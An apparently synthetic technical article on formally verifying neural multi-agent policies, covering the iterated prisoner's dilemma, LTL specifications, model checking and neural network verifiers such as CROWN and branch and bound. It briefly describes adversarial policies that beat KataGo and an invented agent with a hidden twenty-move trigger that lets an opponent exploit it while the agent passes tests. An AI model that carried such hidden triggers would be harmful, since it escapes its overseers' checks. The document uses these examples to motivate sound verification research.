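# Formal verification of behavioral properties in neural multi-agent policies

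## Neural agents, repeated games and what a proof adds to a test

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model of the system allows. It was applied earlier to circuits and computer programs. Here the system is a group of agents, at least one controlled by a neural network, and the property concerns how that agent treats the others, such as never defecting first or always punishing a defection. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. An opponent is any other player whose moves the agent responds to, whether hostile or not.

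### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers often study such conduct in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which two players play for many rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and they score according to this table, which gives the agent's points first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
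| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the agent scores more by defecting whatever the opponent chooses, with 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The opponent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and score 1, although they would each have scored 3 by cooperating. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses T for the lone defector's payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator's payoff, and gives the conditions for a dilemma as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second inequality means that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

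Repetition changes the total payoff from defecting, because a player can make later moves depend on earlier ones. The best-known such rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If an opponent that has been cooperating with tit-for-tat defects, it scores 5 in that round instead of 3, but tit-for-tat defects in the next. If the opponent returns to cooperating immediately, it scores 0 in that next round, for a total of 5 over two rounds instead of 6. If it keeps defecting, it scores 1 in each later round, for a total of 7 over three rounds instead of 9. An opponent that expects enough further rounds therefore scores less by defecting. In a round that both players know is the last, however, no punishment can follow, so defection again scores higher.

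Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this game between programs that people had submitted. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both, the first against a field of 14 and the second against a field of 63, where the players did not know how long a match would last. Knight and colleagues got the second tournament's surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63 percent of the repetitions, so luck played only a small part in its victory. Axelrod attributed its success to several traits, including being "nice" (never the first to defect), provocable and forgiving. The first two are the kind of property one would like to prove of a neural network.

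### Written rules and trained networks

The proof for tit-for-tat itself takes a few lines and requires no test matches. The Fortran function receives the opponent's previous move as a number J, 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and returns J. The surrounding program supplies a 0 before the first round. The function can return 1 only if the opponent has just defected, so tit-for-tat never defects first, against any opponent and in a match of any length.

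Longer programs are harder to read. One entry, called Champion after its author's surname, cooperates for ten moves, plays tit-for-tat for fifteen, and from then on answers a defection only if the opponent's cooperation rate is below 60 percent and a random draw exceeds that rate. Knight and colleagues found that the code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperations, so that, depending on the compiler, the count from one match could carry over into the next. An opponent with 150 cooperations from an earlier match would then seem to be above 60 percent until at least round 250, and Champion would not answer any of its defections between rounds 26 and 250. A test of a single match could not have revealed this bug. We can still conclude firmly from the code that Champion is nice, with or without the bug, because it can defect only after the opponent has defected.

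A neural network has no such lines to follow. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces, for example, one score for each possible move, and the agent makes the move with the highest score.

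In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained players of this sort that were tiny by present standards. The network has 17 inputs, which encode the opponent's first two moves, both players' last two moves, running totals of each side's cooperations and defections, and the round number. A single layer of five nodes is enough for strong play, with 85 weights into the layer and five out of it. No single weight represents niceness or provocability.

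This network has no memory of its own and receives only the facts about the past that its designers chose, whereas a recurrent network keeps its own record. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes a recurrent network as a function r(o, h) = (a, h′), which takes the current observation o and a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and returns an action a and a new hidden state h′ for the next round. A made-up agent with a single hidden number shows how this affects behavior. In every round the agent computes h′ = ReLU(w·h + d), where d is 1 if the opponent defected in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and it defects whenever h′ exceeds 0.01. The hidden state starts at zero. With w = 1, the hidden number never falls, so the agent keeps defecting forever after a single defection by the opponent. With w = 0.9, the number shrinks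 by a tenth in each round where d is 0, so the agent punishes a single defection for 44 rounds and then returns to cooperation. The two agents behave identically in matches of 45 rounds or fewer.

Reinforcement learning can produce either type of network, and training on short matches would not favor one of these weights over the other. The agent plays and collects points, and the training procedure changes the weights to raise the total. Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary version. They kept a population of 40 candidates, scored each against a large collection of opponents, carried the best ten over to the next generation, and filled the other places with altered copies and recombinations. By default, this ran for 500 generations. Reciprocity was not an explicit training goal, but the highest-scoring players did not defect first and were quick to retaliate. That outcome depends on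 the training conditions. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a simulated population of learners with uniform learning rates inevitably ended in permanent defection, while one with varied learning rates moved toward tit-for-tat.

### What a test leaves open

If the weights cannot be read, the natural alternative is to watch the agent play. Harper and colleagues did this with 176 strategies, playing matches of 200 rounds and repeating the whole tournament 50,000 times. The repetitions are less useful for this purpose than their number suggests, because only 53 of the strategies use chance, and two strategies that do not will play exactly the same match every time.

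A single match can be enough to check that a deterministic agent "never defects first", but only for the number of rounds played. Until one side defects, an agent that faces one opponent has only one possible history to respond to, so a 200-round match against a player that always cooperates is conclusive for the first 200 rounds. The result doesn't extend to longer matches, because the running totals and the round number grow to values that the network has never received before.

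Punishment is much harder to test, because the number of possible histories doubles with each move of the opponent. Another invented agent plays tit-for-tat, but if the opponent's first twenty moves match a certain irregular sequence, it cooperates for the rest of the match, whatever the opponent does. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty moves. In 5,000 test matches against opponents that choose each move by coin flip, the chance that at least one produces the sequence is about half a percent. Opponents that always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat will never produce it. The agent will almost certainly pass these tests, yet an opponent that plays the sequence and then always defects scores 5 points a round for the remaining 180 rounds of a 200-round match. Training can produce similar behavior. When Harper and colleagues trained players to spread through a simulated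 population, two of the results were "handshaking" strategies, in which a particular opening serves as a signal that determines how the player treats its partner afterwards.

Statistics can quantify the remaining doubt, but it can require many test runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε runs. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs after 300,000 training runs. An ordinary number of random tests would have missed the fall. When they used data from earlier, clumsier versions of the agents to choose difficult starting positions, they needed a median of 33 runs to find a failure. A failure rate applies only to the distribution from which the test cases were drawn, and an opponent in a game can present the agent with a different distribution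 of situations.

A policy that performs very well in ordinary play can still fail against an opponent trained to exploit it, as happened with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an adversary with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. Using only legal moves, it lured KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured, a tactic that millions of games of self-play had evidently not prepared KataGo for. KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to the training data. This dealt with failures that had already been found, but according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly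 trained adversary still won 56 percent of its games against the updated program, even when that program was allowed a generous amount of search.

### Model checking

A proof has to cover opponents that nobody thought of. It also has to cover the closed loop of agents and environment, in which each action changes what the agents observe next. Checking each decision separately is not enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up.

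Model checking is the classical way to get such a proof. As Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe it in *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, an algorithm decides whether an abstract model of the system satisfies a specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what holds always, next or eventually. If the model does not satisfy the specification, the algorithm returns a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that breaks the property.

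A model of tit-for-tat is small enough to check by hand. Each state records the moves in the last round, writing the agent's move first and using C for cooperation and D for defection. Transitions lead from each state to the states that can come next.

| State | Agent's next move | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| CC | C | CC, CD |
| CD | D | DC, DD |
| DC | C | CC, CD |
| DD | D | DC, DD |

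Play begins in CC or CD, since tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. Every state has two successors because the model leaves the opponent's move open, which is called non-determinism. One property to check is that the agent answers each defection with a defection in the next round. The opponent has just defected in CD and DD, and all successors of these two states begin with D, so the property holds. Checking eight transitions therefore proves the property for every opponent and every length of match.

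The same property fails for a more patient rule, which defects only after two defections in a row. The counterexample, which anyone can replay, is two rounds long: the opponent defects in the first, and the agent cooperates in the second. The same method would also find the failure in the agent with the secret sequence of twenty moves. Its model needs only a few dozen states to track how far the opponent has followed the sequence, and a search through them would find the moves that trigger the failure without relying on luck.

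Neural networks are hard to verify because they have so many states. The hidden state consists of real numbers, and even the one-number agent with w = 0.9 can reach more and more distinct values as play goes on, so no table can hold them all. Verifiers for neural agents therefore calculate with sets of states, often somewhat larger than the true sets. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

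Hosseini and colleagues compare two verification methods on a recurrent network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. At every step the network computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), then updates its output to z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z), starting from zero. The property to verify is that z stays at or below 2 for three steps. The first method, bound propagation, tracks a range for each quantity. It finds that y₁ is between 0 and 1 and y₂ is between 0 and 2, which would allow z to rise by 1 at each step and reach 3, so it returns "unknown". In fact z stays at zero, because y₁ and y₂ are computed from the same inputs and y₁ can never exceed y₂. Bound propagation misses this because it treats the two ranges separately. The second method encodes the whole calculation exactly as a mixed-integer linear program and proves the property. It is complete as well as sound, whereas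 bound propagation is only sound, but its search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

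## What "never defects first" and "always punishes defection" mean exactly

The phrase "never defects first" is too ambiguous for a verifier to check. For example, it is unclear whether an agent defects first if both players defect for the first time in the same round. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, removes such ambiguities because each of its formulas is either true or false of any given course of play.

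### Operators and formulas

The logic's basic statements, called atoms, describe a single round, such as "the agent cooperates" or "the opponent defects". NOT, AND and IMPLIES combine them in the usual way. LTL adds operators that refer to later rounds.

| Formula | True in a round if |
|---|---|
| NEXT p | p is true in the next round |
| ALWAYS p | p is true in this round and every later one |
| EVENTUALLY p | p is true in this round or some later one |
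| p UNTIL q | q is true in this round or some later one, and p is true in every round before that |
| q RELEASE p | p is true up to and including the first round in which q is true, or forever if q never becomes true |

A policy has a property if its formula is true at the start of every course of play the model allows. In the version of LTL that Hosseini and colleagues use for neural agents, the atoms are linear inequalities over the state of the environment, so the environment must record the players' moves as numbers. Because the atoms do not refer to an agent's hidden state, the same formula applies to a written rule, a feed-forward network and a recurrent network.

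"Never defects first" becomes:

(opponent defects) RELEASE (agent cooperates)

The RELEASE formula requires the agent to cooperate up to and including the round of the opponent's first defection, and forever if the opponent never defects. After that first defection, the formula requires nothing more, and the agent may defect for the rest of the match. UNTIL would be the wrong operator because "(agent cooperates) UNTIL (opponent defects)" requires the opponent to defect at some point, so it is false when both players cooperate forever.

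"Always punishes defection" becomes:

ALWAYS ((opponent defects) IMPLIES NEXT (agent defects))

In a match of fixed length, the formula has to leave out the last round, since no punishment can follow it.

Forgiveness is harder to define because it can contradict punishment. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the very next turn. By that measure, an agent that always punishes never forgives, and even tit-for-tat, whose forgiveness Axelrod praised, scores zero. To make the two compatible, we can let forgiveness depend on the opponent's return to cooperation. "Forgives within k rounds" then means that the agent cooperates whenever the opponent has cooperated in each of the last k rounds:

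ALWAYS ((opponent cooperates in this round and the next k − 1) IMPLIES NEXTᵏ (agent cooperates))

Here NEXTᵏ stands for k NEXTs in a row. Tit-for-tat is the only policy that satisfies all three formulas with k = 1, because together they fix the opening move and the reply to each of the opponent's moves. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013) gives tit-for-tat as an expression in a logic of actions: test the opponent's last move, reward or punish it, and repeat. Unlike that expression, which describes a single policy, an LTL formula usually admits many, so it is more useful for a trained network that nobody expects to match a known rule exactly.

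The two one-number agents from the previous section show what the forgiveness formula adds. Both never defect first and always punish defection. With w = 1, the formula is false for every k. With w = 0.9, the smallest k that makes it true is 66. This agent punishes a single defection for 44 rounds, but repeated defections raise its hidden number and prolong the punishment. Two defections in a row raise the number to 1.9, and the agent then punishes for 50 rounds after the second one. During a long run of defections, the number approaches 10, which takes 66 rounds to decay.

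### Safety and liveness

All three formulas are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a safety property fails, a finite stretch of play is enough to show it. An agent that defects in round 7 against an opponent that has cooperated so far has violated "never defects first", whatever happens in later rounds.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can refute it. Forgiveness without a deadline is an example:

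ALWAYS ((ALWAYS opponent cooperates) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY (agent cooperates))

An agent that has defected for a thousand rounds against a cooperating opponent may still cooperate in the next, so no finite match can prove that an agent violates this formula. We know that the agent with w = 1 violates it only because we can see from its weights that the hidden number never falls. Adding a deadline of k rounds makes forgiveness a safety property, but someone has to choose k. Any violation of a safety property can be shown in a finite number of rounds, but proving that the property holds can still be hard if the game has no fixed end.

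### Hard cases

Suppose both players cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth. RELEASE requires the agent to cooperate through the round in which the opponent first defects, so the agent has violated "never defects first". A more lenient formula would require cooperation only before that round. The choice makes no difference for a proof that covers every opponent. The agent picks its tenth move without seeing the opponent's, so it would also defect against an opponent that cooperates in round ten, and would then be the first to defect. The strict and lenient versions can differ only if the model restricts the opponent, for instance to one particular network that always defects in round ten.

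What if the opponent defects by accident? The formulas refer only to moves, so a slip counts as a defection and the agent has to punish it. This rules out some sensible policies, including the patient rule from the previous section, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls Tit for Two Tats, and Generous Tit-for-Tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. One could tolerate single slips by weakening the formula:

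ALWAYS ((opponent defects AND NEXT opponent defects) IMPLIES NEXT NEXT (agent defects))

Tit for Two Tats satisfies this version, but an opponent can exploit it by defecting every other round. The opponent then alternates between scoring 5 and 3, for an average of 4 per round, compared with 3 if it always cooperated. Generous Tit-for-Tat makes random choices, so the natural guarantee for it is probabilistic.

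Labels from experiments are even looser. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a model counts as a "strict reciprocator" if it cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after the opponent cooperates and less than 10 percent of the time after the opponent defects. Such a model could leave one defection in twenty unpunished and defect after a third of the opponent's cooperative moves.

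Misread moves cause a more serious problem, because no deterministic policy can satisfy both main formulas once the model allows them. In one possible match, the opponent defects in round one and the agent reads the move correctly. In another, the opponent cooperates but the agent reads a defection. The agent has the same information in both matches, so a deterministic agent makes the same second move. If it defects, it defects first against the cooperator, and if it cooperates, it leaves a real defection unpunished. Replacing "opponent defects" with "agent observes a defection" would let tit-for-tat satisfy both formulas again, but the guarantee would no longer protect a cooperative opponent from undeserved punishment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) mentions the same risk of punishing an innocent partner and notes that the drawbacks of punishment must be weighed against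 its deterrent effect.

An agent can also satisfy "never defects first" trivially by always cooperating, and "always punishes defection" by always defecting. A proof of only one of the two properties is therefore weak evidence that the agent reciprocates.

| Policy | Never defects first | Always punishes | Forgives within k rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | yes | no | k = 1 |
| Always defect | no | yes | never |
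| Tit-for-tat | yes | yes | k = 1 |
| Tit for Two Tats | yes | no | k = 1 |
| One-number agent, w = 1 | yes | yes | never |
| One-number agent, w = 0.9 | yes | yes | k = 66 |

Even an agent that satisfies all three formulas can end up with a bad outcome, because the formulas describe one player and the outcome depends on both. Suppose agents A and B both always punish defection, and A defects once. B must defect in the next round, A must punish that defection in the round after, and so on. Every later round contains at least one defection, so mutual cooperation never returns. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) shows that two tit-for-tat players who start with one cooperation and one defection swap roles every round forever. With the payoffs used here, they average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. If two agents that always punish defection ever defect in the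 same round, both defect in every later round and get 1 point each per round.

Forgiveness as defined above does not help, since tit-for-tat already forgives after one round of cooperation. The feud continues because each punishment counts as a new defection. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) includes a test scenario with a tit-for-tat partner that occasionally defects unprompted, and warns that a strict tit-for-tat player would fall into this alternation. We could exempt punishments by requiring an answer only if the agent itself had cooperated in the round before the opponent's defection:

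ALWAYS ((agent cooperates AND NEXT opponent defects) IMPLIES NEXT NEXT (agent defects))

If the formula has a separate clause for a defection in the first round, two such agents can return to cooperation after one punishment. But this formula is too weak to guarantee deterrence. Against an opponent that always defects, it allows the agent to cooperate twice, defect twice, and repeat. The opponent then averages 3 points per round, the same as it would get by cooperating.

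### How many histories a proof must cover

The two main properties require very different amounts of checking. In a match of T rounds, a deterministic policy that sees only past moves can face 2^(t−1) possible histories before round t, one for each sequence of opponent moves, because the opponent's moves determine the agent's own.

Checking "never defects first" requires only one history per round, the one in which the opponent has always cooperated. A match of T rounds has T such histories, so a single match can show whether the property holds.

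For "always punishes", every history that ends with an opponent's defection matters. In round t, the last of the opponent's t − 1 moves is fixed and the other t − 2 are free, so there are 2^(t−2) such histories. Adding them up from round 2 to round T gives

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−2) = 2^(T−1) − 1.

For T = 20 there are 524,287 histories, and a computer can try them all, even for a recurrent network. For T = 50 there are about 5.6 × 10^14, which would take about 18 years to try at a million per second.

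A policy that sees only the last m rounds is much easier to check. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^m possible inputs once the window is full, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes, plus a smaller number for the opening rounds. For m = 1, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five input states, four for the possible outcomes of the previous round and one for the start. Even for m = 10 there are only 1,048,576 full windows. We can therefore run the network on every input, record its outputs in a table and apply ordinary model checking to it, as with tit-for-tat. The result is exact and holds for matches of any length. The model checker should follow the transitions from the start of play, because a wrong output is not a violation if its input can never occur.

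Whether a network needs a neural verifier therefore depends more on how many different inputs it can receive than on its size. In a 200-round match, for example, many histories give the network that Harper and colleagues trained the same running totals. Multiplying the possible values of its inputs gives at most about 172 million combinations, which a computer can easily try on so small a network. Neural verifiers become necessary when enumeration is infeasible, for example when the agent has a real-valued hidden state and the match is long or endless, when the window is long, or when the observations are images or continuous measurements.

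### Defection in grid worlds

So far, "defects" has been the name of a move. Many experiments with neural agents instead use small grid worlds where agents walk around and collect things, and no single move is labeled defection.

The Coin Game, called Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017), comes closest to the original dilemma. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) describes a version in which a red and a blue agent move on an 8 × 8 grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. We could define defection as taking a coin of the other agent's color. "Never defects first" then needs no further change, but "always punishes" does, because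 the nearest coin of the opponent's color may be up to 14 steps away, or there may be none on the board. NEXT has to become "within k steps", and even then the opponent might reach the coin first.

Defection is harder to define in Harvest and Cleanup. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied both games with five players who earn 1 point for each apple. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and an area stripped completely never recovers, so picking an apple is harmless in a full patch but destructive in a nearly empty one. The number of players also matters. When Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents in a similar game, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while groups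 of five to seven ate everything.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and slows the growth of apples until some player leaves the apple field to clean. In this game, defecting means failing to clean, which does not happen at any particular step. An agent that is picking apples may be free-riding, or it may have just finished its turn at cleaning.

For this reason, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperation and defection are properties of policies, not single actions. They define a sequential social dilemma as a game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection. Pairs of policies from these sets play whole episodes, and their average scores fill a two-by-two table like that of the prisoner's dilemma. The game is a dilemma if, from some starting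 state, R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds.

Leibo and colleagues propose sorting policies into cooperating and defecting sets using two thresholds on a measure of behavior. A policy below the lower threshold cooperates, one above the higher threshold defects, and one in between belongs to neither set. In the apple-collecting game Gathering, agents can fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. There, they measured aggressiveness by how often a policy used the beam while both players were present.

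Later work has kept this structure. *SocialJax* (2025) uses separate sets of cooperators and defectors for games with many players, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) does so for games in which the players' rewards differ. Policies are still sorted by experiment. Hughes and colleagues say that it is not feasible to determine the cooperating and defecting policies analytically in such games. They produced these policies by changing the environment. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean. Willis and colleagues treat cooperation as a matter of degree and count agents as fully cooperative if together they earn as much as agents trained to maximize the group's total.

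These definitions work well for deciding whether a game is a dilemma, but a verifier's formulas require an atom that is true or false at a given moment, and a policy's average beam use describes its behavior as a whole. The most direct solution is to define defection with a rule about events. For Harvest, the rule could follow the restriction that Hughes and colleagues imposed, so that an agent defects when it picks an apple in a sparse area. For Cleanup, an agent could count as defecting when it has not cleaned for k steps. For Gathering, the model could count beam shots over the last hundred steps and compare the count with a limit.

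Any such rule can misclassify an agent that cooperates in an unexpected way. In Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, Leibo and colleagues observed two kinds of cooperation. Some wolves met before hunting, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. A rule that required the wolves to travel together would have classed the waiting wolf as a defector.

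Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this problem by defining defection through its value. Their agent first learns a cooperative policy and an estimate of the points that each action brings the partner in the long run. During play, it compares the partner's actual action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen:

debit = partner's expected score after the actual action − partner's expected score after the cooperative action

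The agent adds up these debits. When the total exceeds a threshold, it switches to a defecting policy for k turns, with k large enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. Two actions with the same value for the partner produce the same debit, so an unusual but harmless way of playing does not trigger punishment. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a running score to decide when its agent should switch between cooperating and defecting.

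A running total fits easily into LTL, since "the debit exceeds the threshold" is a linear inequality. But the debit comes from a learned estimate, usually another neural network. Even if a verifier proves that the agent punishes whenever the estimated debit exceeds the threshold, the agent might still punish an innocent partner because the estimate is wrong. Misread moves cause the same problem, but here the error comes from the agent's own judgment of what it saw.

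With more than two players, the formula also has to specify whose defection the agent punishes and how. Morri and colleagues limit their method to two players partly because the agent then has only one opponent who could defect or be punished. In Harvest, an agent that punishes overharvesting by overharvesting too hurts everyone, including the players who held back. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a beam that fines a single player, so in their version "punishes" could mean fining the defector.

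## Proving one decision of one network

The simplest question for a neural verifier is whether the network makes a single decision correctly, choosing the required action for every observation in a given region. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider the tools for it the most mature in the field. The region is usually a box, which gives each input a range, sometimes with further linear constraints. For an agent that should always punish defection, we could take all observations in which the opponent has just defected and check that the agent defects on each.

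*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers, which are the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. One property requires the network to advise "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The region for this property spans distances from 250 to 400 feet and directions from 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, so it contains infinitely many observations.

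### Turning a choice into an inequality

An agent that picks the higher-scoring of two actions cooperates when the score for cooperating minus the score for defecting is positive. With more actions, the required action must score higher than every other action, so "strong right" needs four inequalities. An action is ruled out if, at each point of the region, at least one other action scores higher. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) adds layers to the network that combine these differences into one number, which is positive exactly when the property holds. The verifier then checks whether the minimum of that number over the region is positive. If it is not, the input that produces the minimum is a counterexample.

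A made-up agent with a single observation o between 0 and 1 shows how this works. Its network computes

h₁ = ReLU(o + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(o)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The score for cooperating is h₁ and the score for defecting is h₂ + 0.5, so the agent cooperates when s is positive. Because o is never negative, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. This gives s = (o + 1) − o − 0.5 = 0.5 for every observation, so the agent always cooperates.

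Interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation, cannot prove this. They give h₁ a range from 1 to 2 and h₂ a range from 0 to 1, so the bounds on s are 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. As in the earlier recurrent example, the method treats the two ranges as independent, although h₁ is 1 only at o = 0 and h₂ is 1 only at o = 1.

Linear bounds avoid this error by keeping o in the formulas h₁ = o + 1 and h₂ = o. When we subtract one from the other, o cancels and leaves s = 0.5. Interval bounds also succeed if we first cut the range of o into four equal parts. In the first part, o is between 0 and 0.25, so h₁ is at least 1, h₂ is at most 0.25, and s is at least 0.25. The other three parts give the same lower bound, because h₁ and h₂ rise by equal amounts from one part to the next. Two halves are not enough, because they give a lower bound of exactly 0.

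### Linear relaxation

The linear bounds were exact in this example because neither ReLU switches between its two modes. A ReLU always outputs its input if the input's lower bound l ≥ 0, and always outputs 0 if the upper bound u ≤ 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such units stable. An unstable unit has l < 0 < u, so its graph bends between l and u and no single line can match it.

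CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, encloses the kinked graph between two lines:

α·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. To find a lower bound on s, CROWN starts from the output and works backward. It replaces a ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU has a positive weight in s, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear formula in the values of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Minimizing a linear formula over a box is easy, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller.

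CROWN computes the bounds l and u for each ReLU by first running the same procedure on the earlier layers. For a network with m layers of n nodes each, the total work grows as m²n³, which is slow compared with an exponential search. The method also works for smooth functions such as tanh, which many recurrent networks use.

Relaxation loses precision when ReLUs are unstable. Suppose we keep h₁ and h₂ but let o range from −2 to 1 and set s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. Since h₁ is never smaller than h₂, s is always at least 0.1. But both ReLUs are now unstable, with inputs from −1 to 2 for h₁ and from −2 to 1 for h₂. CROWN's lines give

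s ≥ α(o + 1) − (o + 2)/3 + 0.1

CROWN's original rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower line and the ReLU. For h₁ this is α = 1, and the formula's minimum is −0.9, at o = −2, which is the same as the interval bound. With α = 1/3, o cancels and the bound improves to about −0.23. So the lower line that fits h₁ most closely doesn't give the best bound on s. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) likewise found that tighter lines can lead to looser bounds on the output.

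A successor, α-CROWN (described in *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early leaves the bound looser but still sound. In our example, 1/3 is already the best slope, so the property remains unproved. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), which propagates such bounds over time, linear relaxation is still the basis of state-of-the-art network verification.

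### Branch and bound

Cutting the range of o into four parts was a simple case of branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole region and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it runs the network on some points of the region, and any point that violates the property is a counterexample. If it finds none, it divides the region and treats each part the same way, discarding a part once its lower bound is positive.

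Dividing the region by cutting input ranges takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving each input range of the 17-input network that Harper and colleagues trained would produce 131,072 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead splits on unstable ReLUs, with one case where the ReLU's input is negative and another where it is zero or positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer causes relaxation error. A ReLU network with 17 inputs and five hidden nodes has at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations of cases.

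Splitting once, on the sign of o + 1, is enough to prove the property that α-CROWN could not. If o + 1 is at least 0, then o lies between −1 and 1, h₁ equals o + 1, and the upper line for h₂ becomes (o + 1)/2. So s ≥ (o + 1)/2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If o + 1 is negative, both ReLUs output 0 and s is exactly 0.1.

Here the split only shortened the range of o. With several inputs, a split may add a condition such as x − y ≥ 0, which cuts diagonally through the box. CROWN cannot use such a condition. Linear programming can, but it is much slower. Wang, Zhang and colleagues solved this with β-CROWN, which subtracts β(x − y) from s, where β is zero or positive. Wherever the condition holds, the subtraction cannot increase the value, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on s. For example, if x and y lie between −1 and 1 and s = x − y + 0.1, the box alone gives a lower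 bound of −1.9. With β = 1, x and y cancel and the bound becomes 0.1. The verifier adjusts β by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes.

On an image-recognition benchmark, β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming, and the tool built on it won the 2021 verification competition. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers recompute the bounds after each split to slow this growth. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that scalability depends on which neuron the verifier splits next. A widely used rule is to pick the split with the largest estimated improvement in the bound.

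### The exact encoding

Another approach is to write the whole question as a mixed-integer linear program and give it to a general-purpose solver. For an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, Tjeng and colleagues add one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·δ

y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

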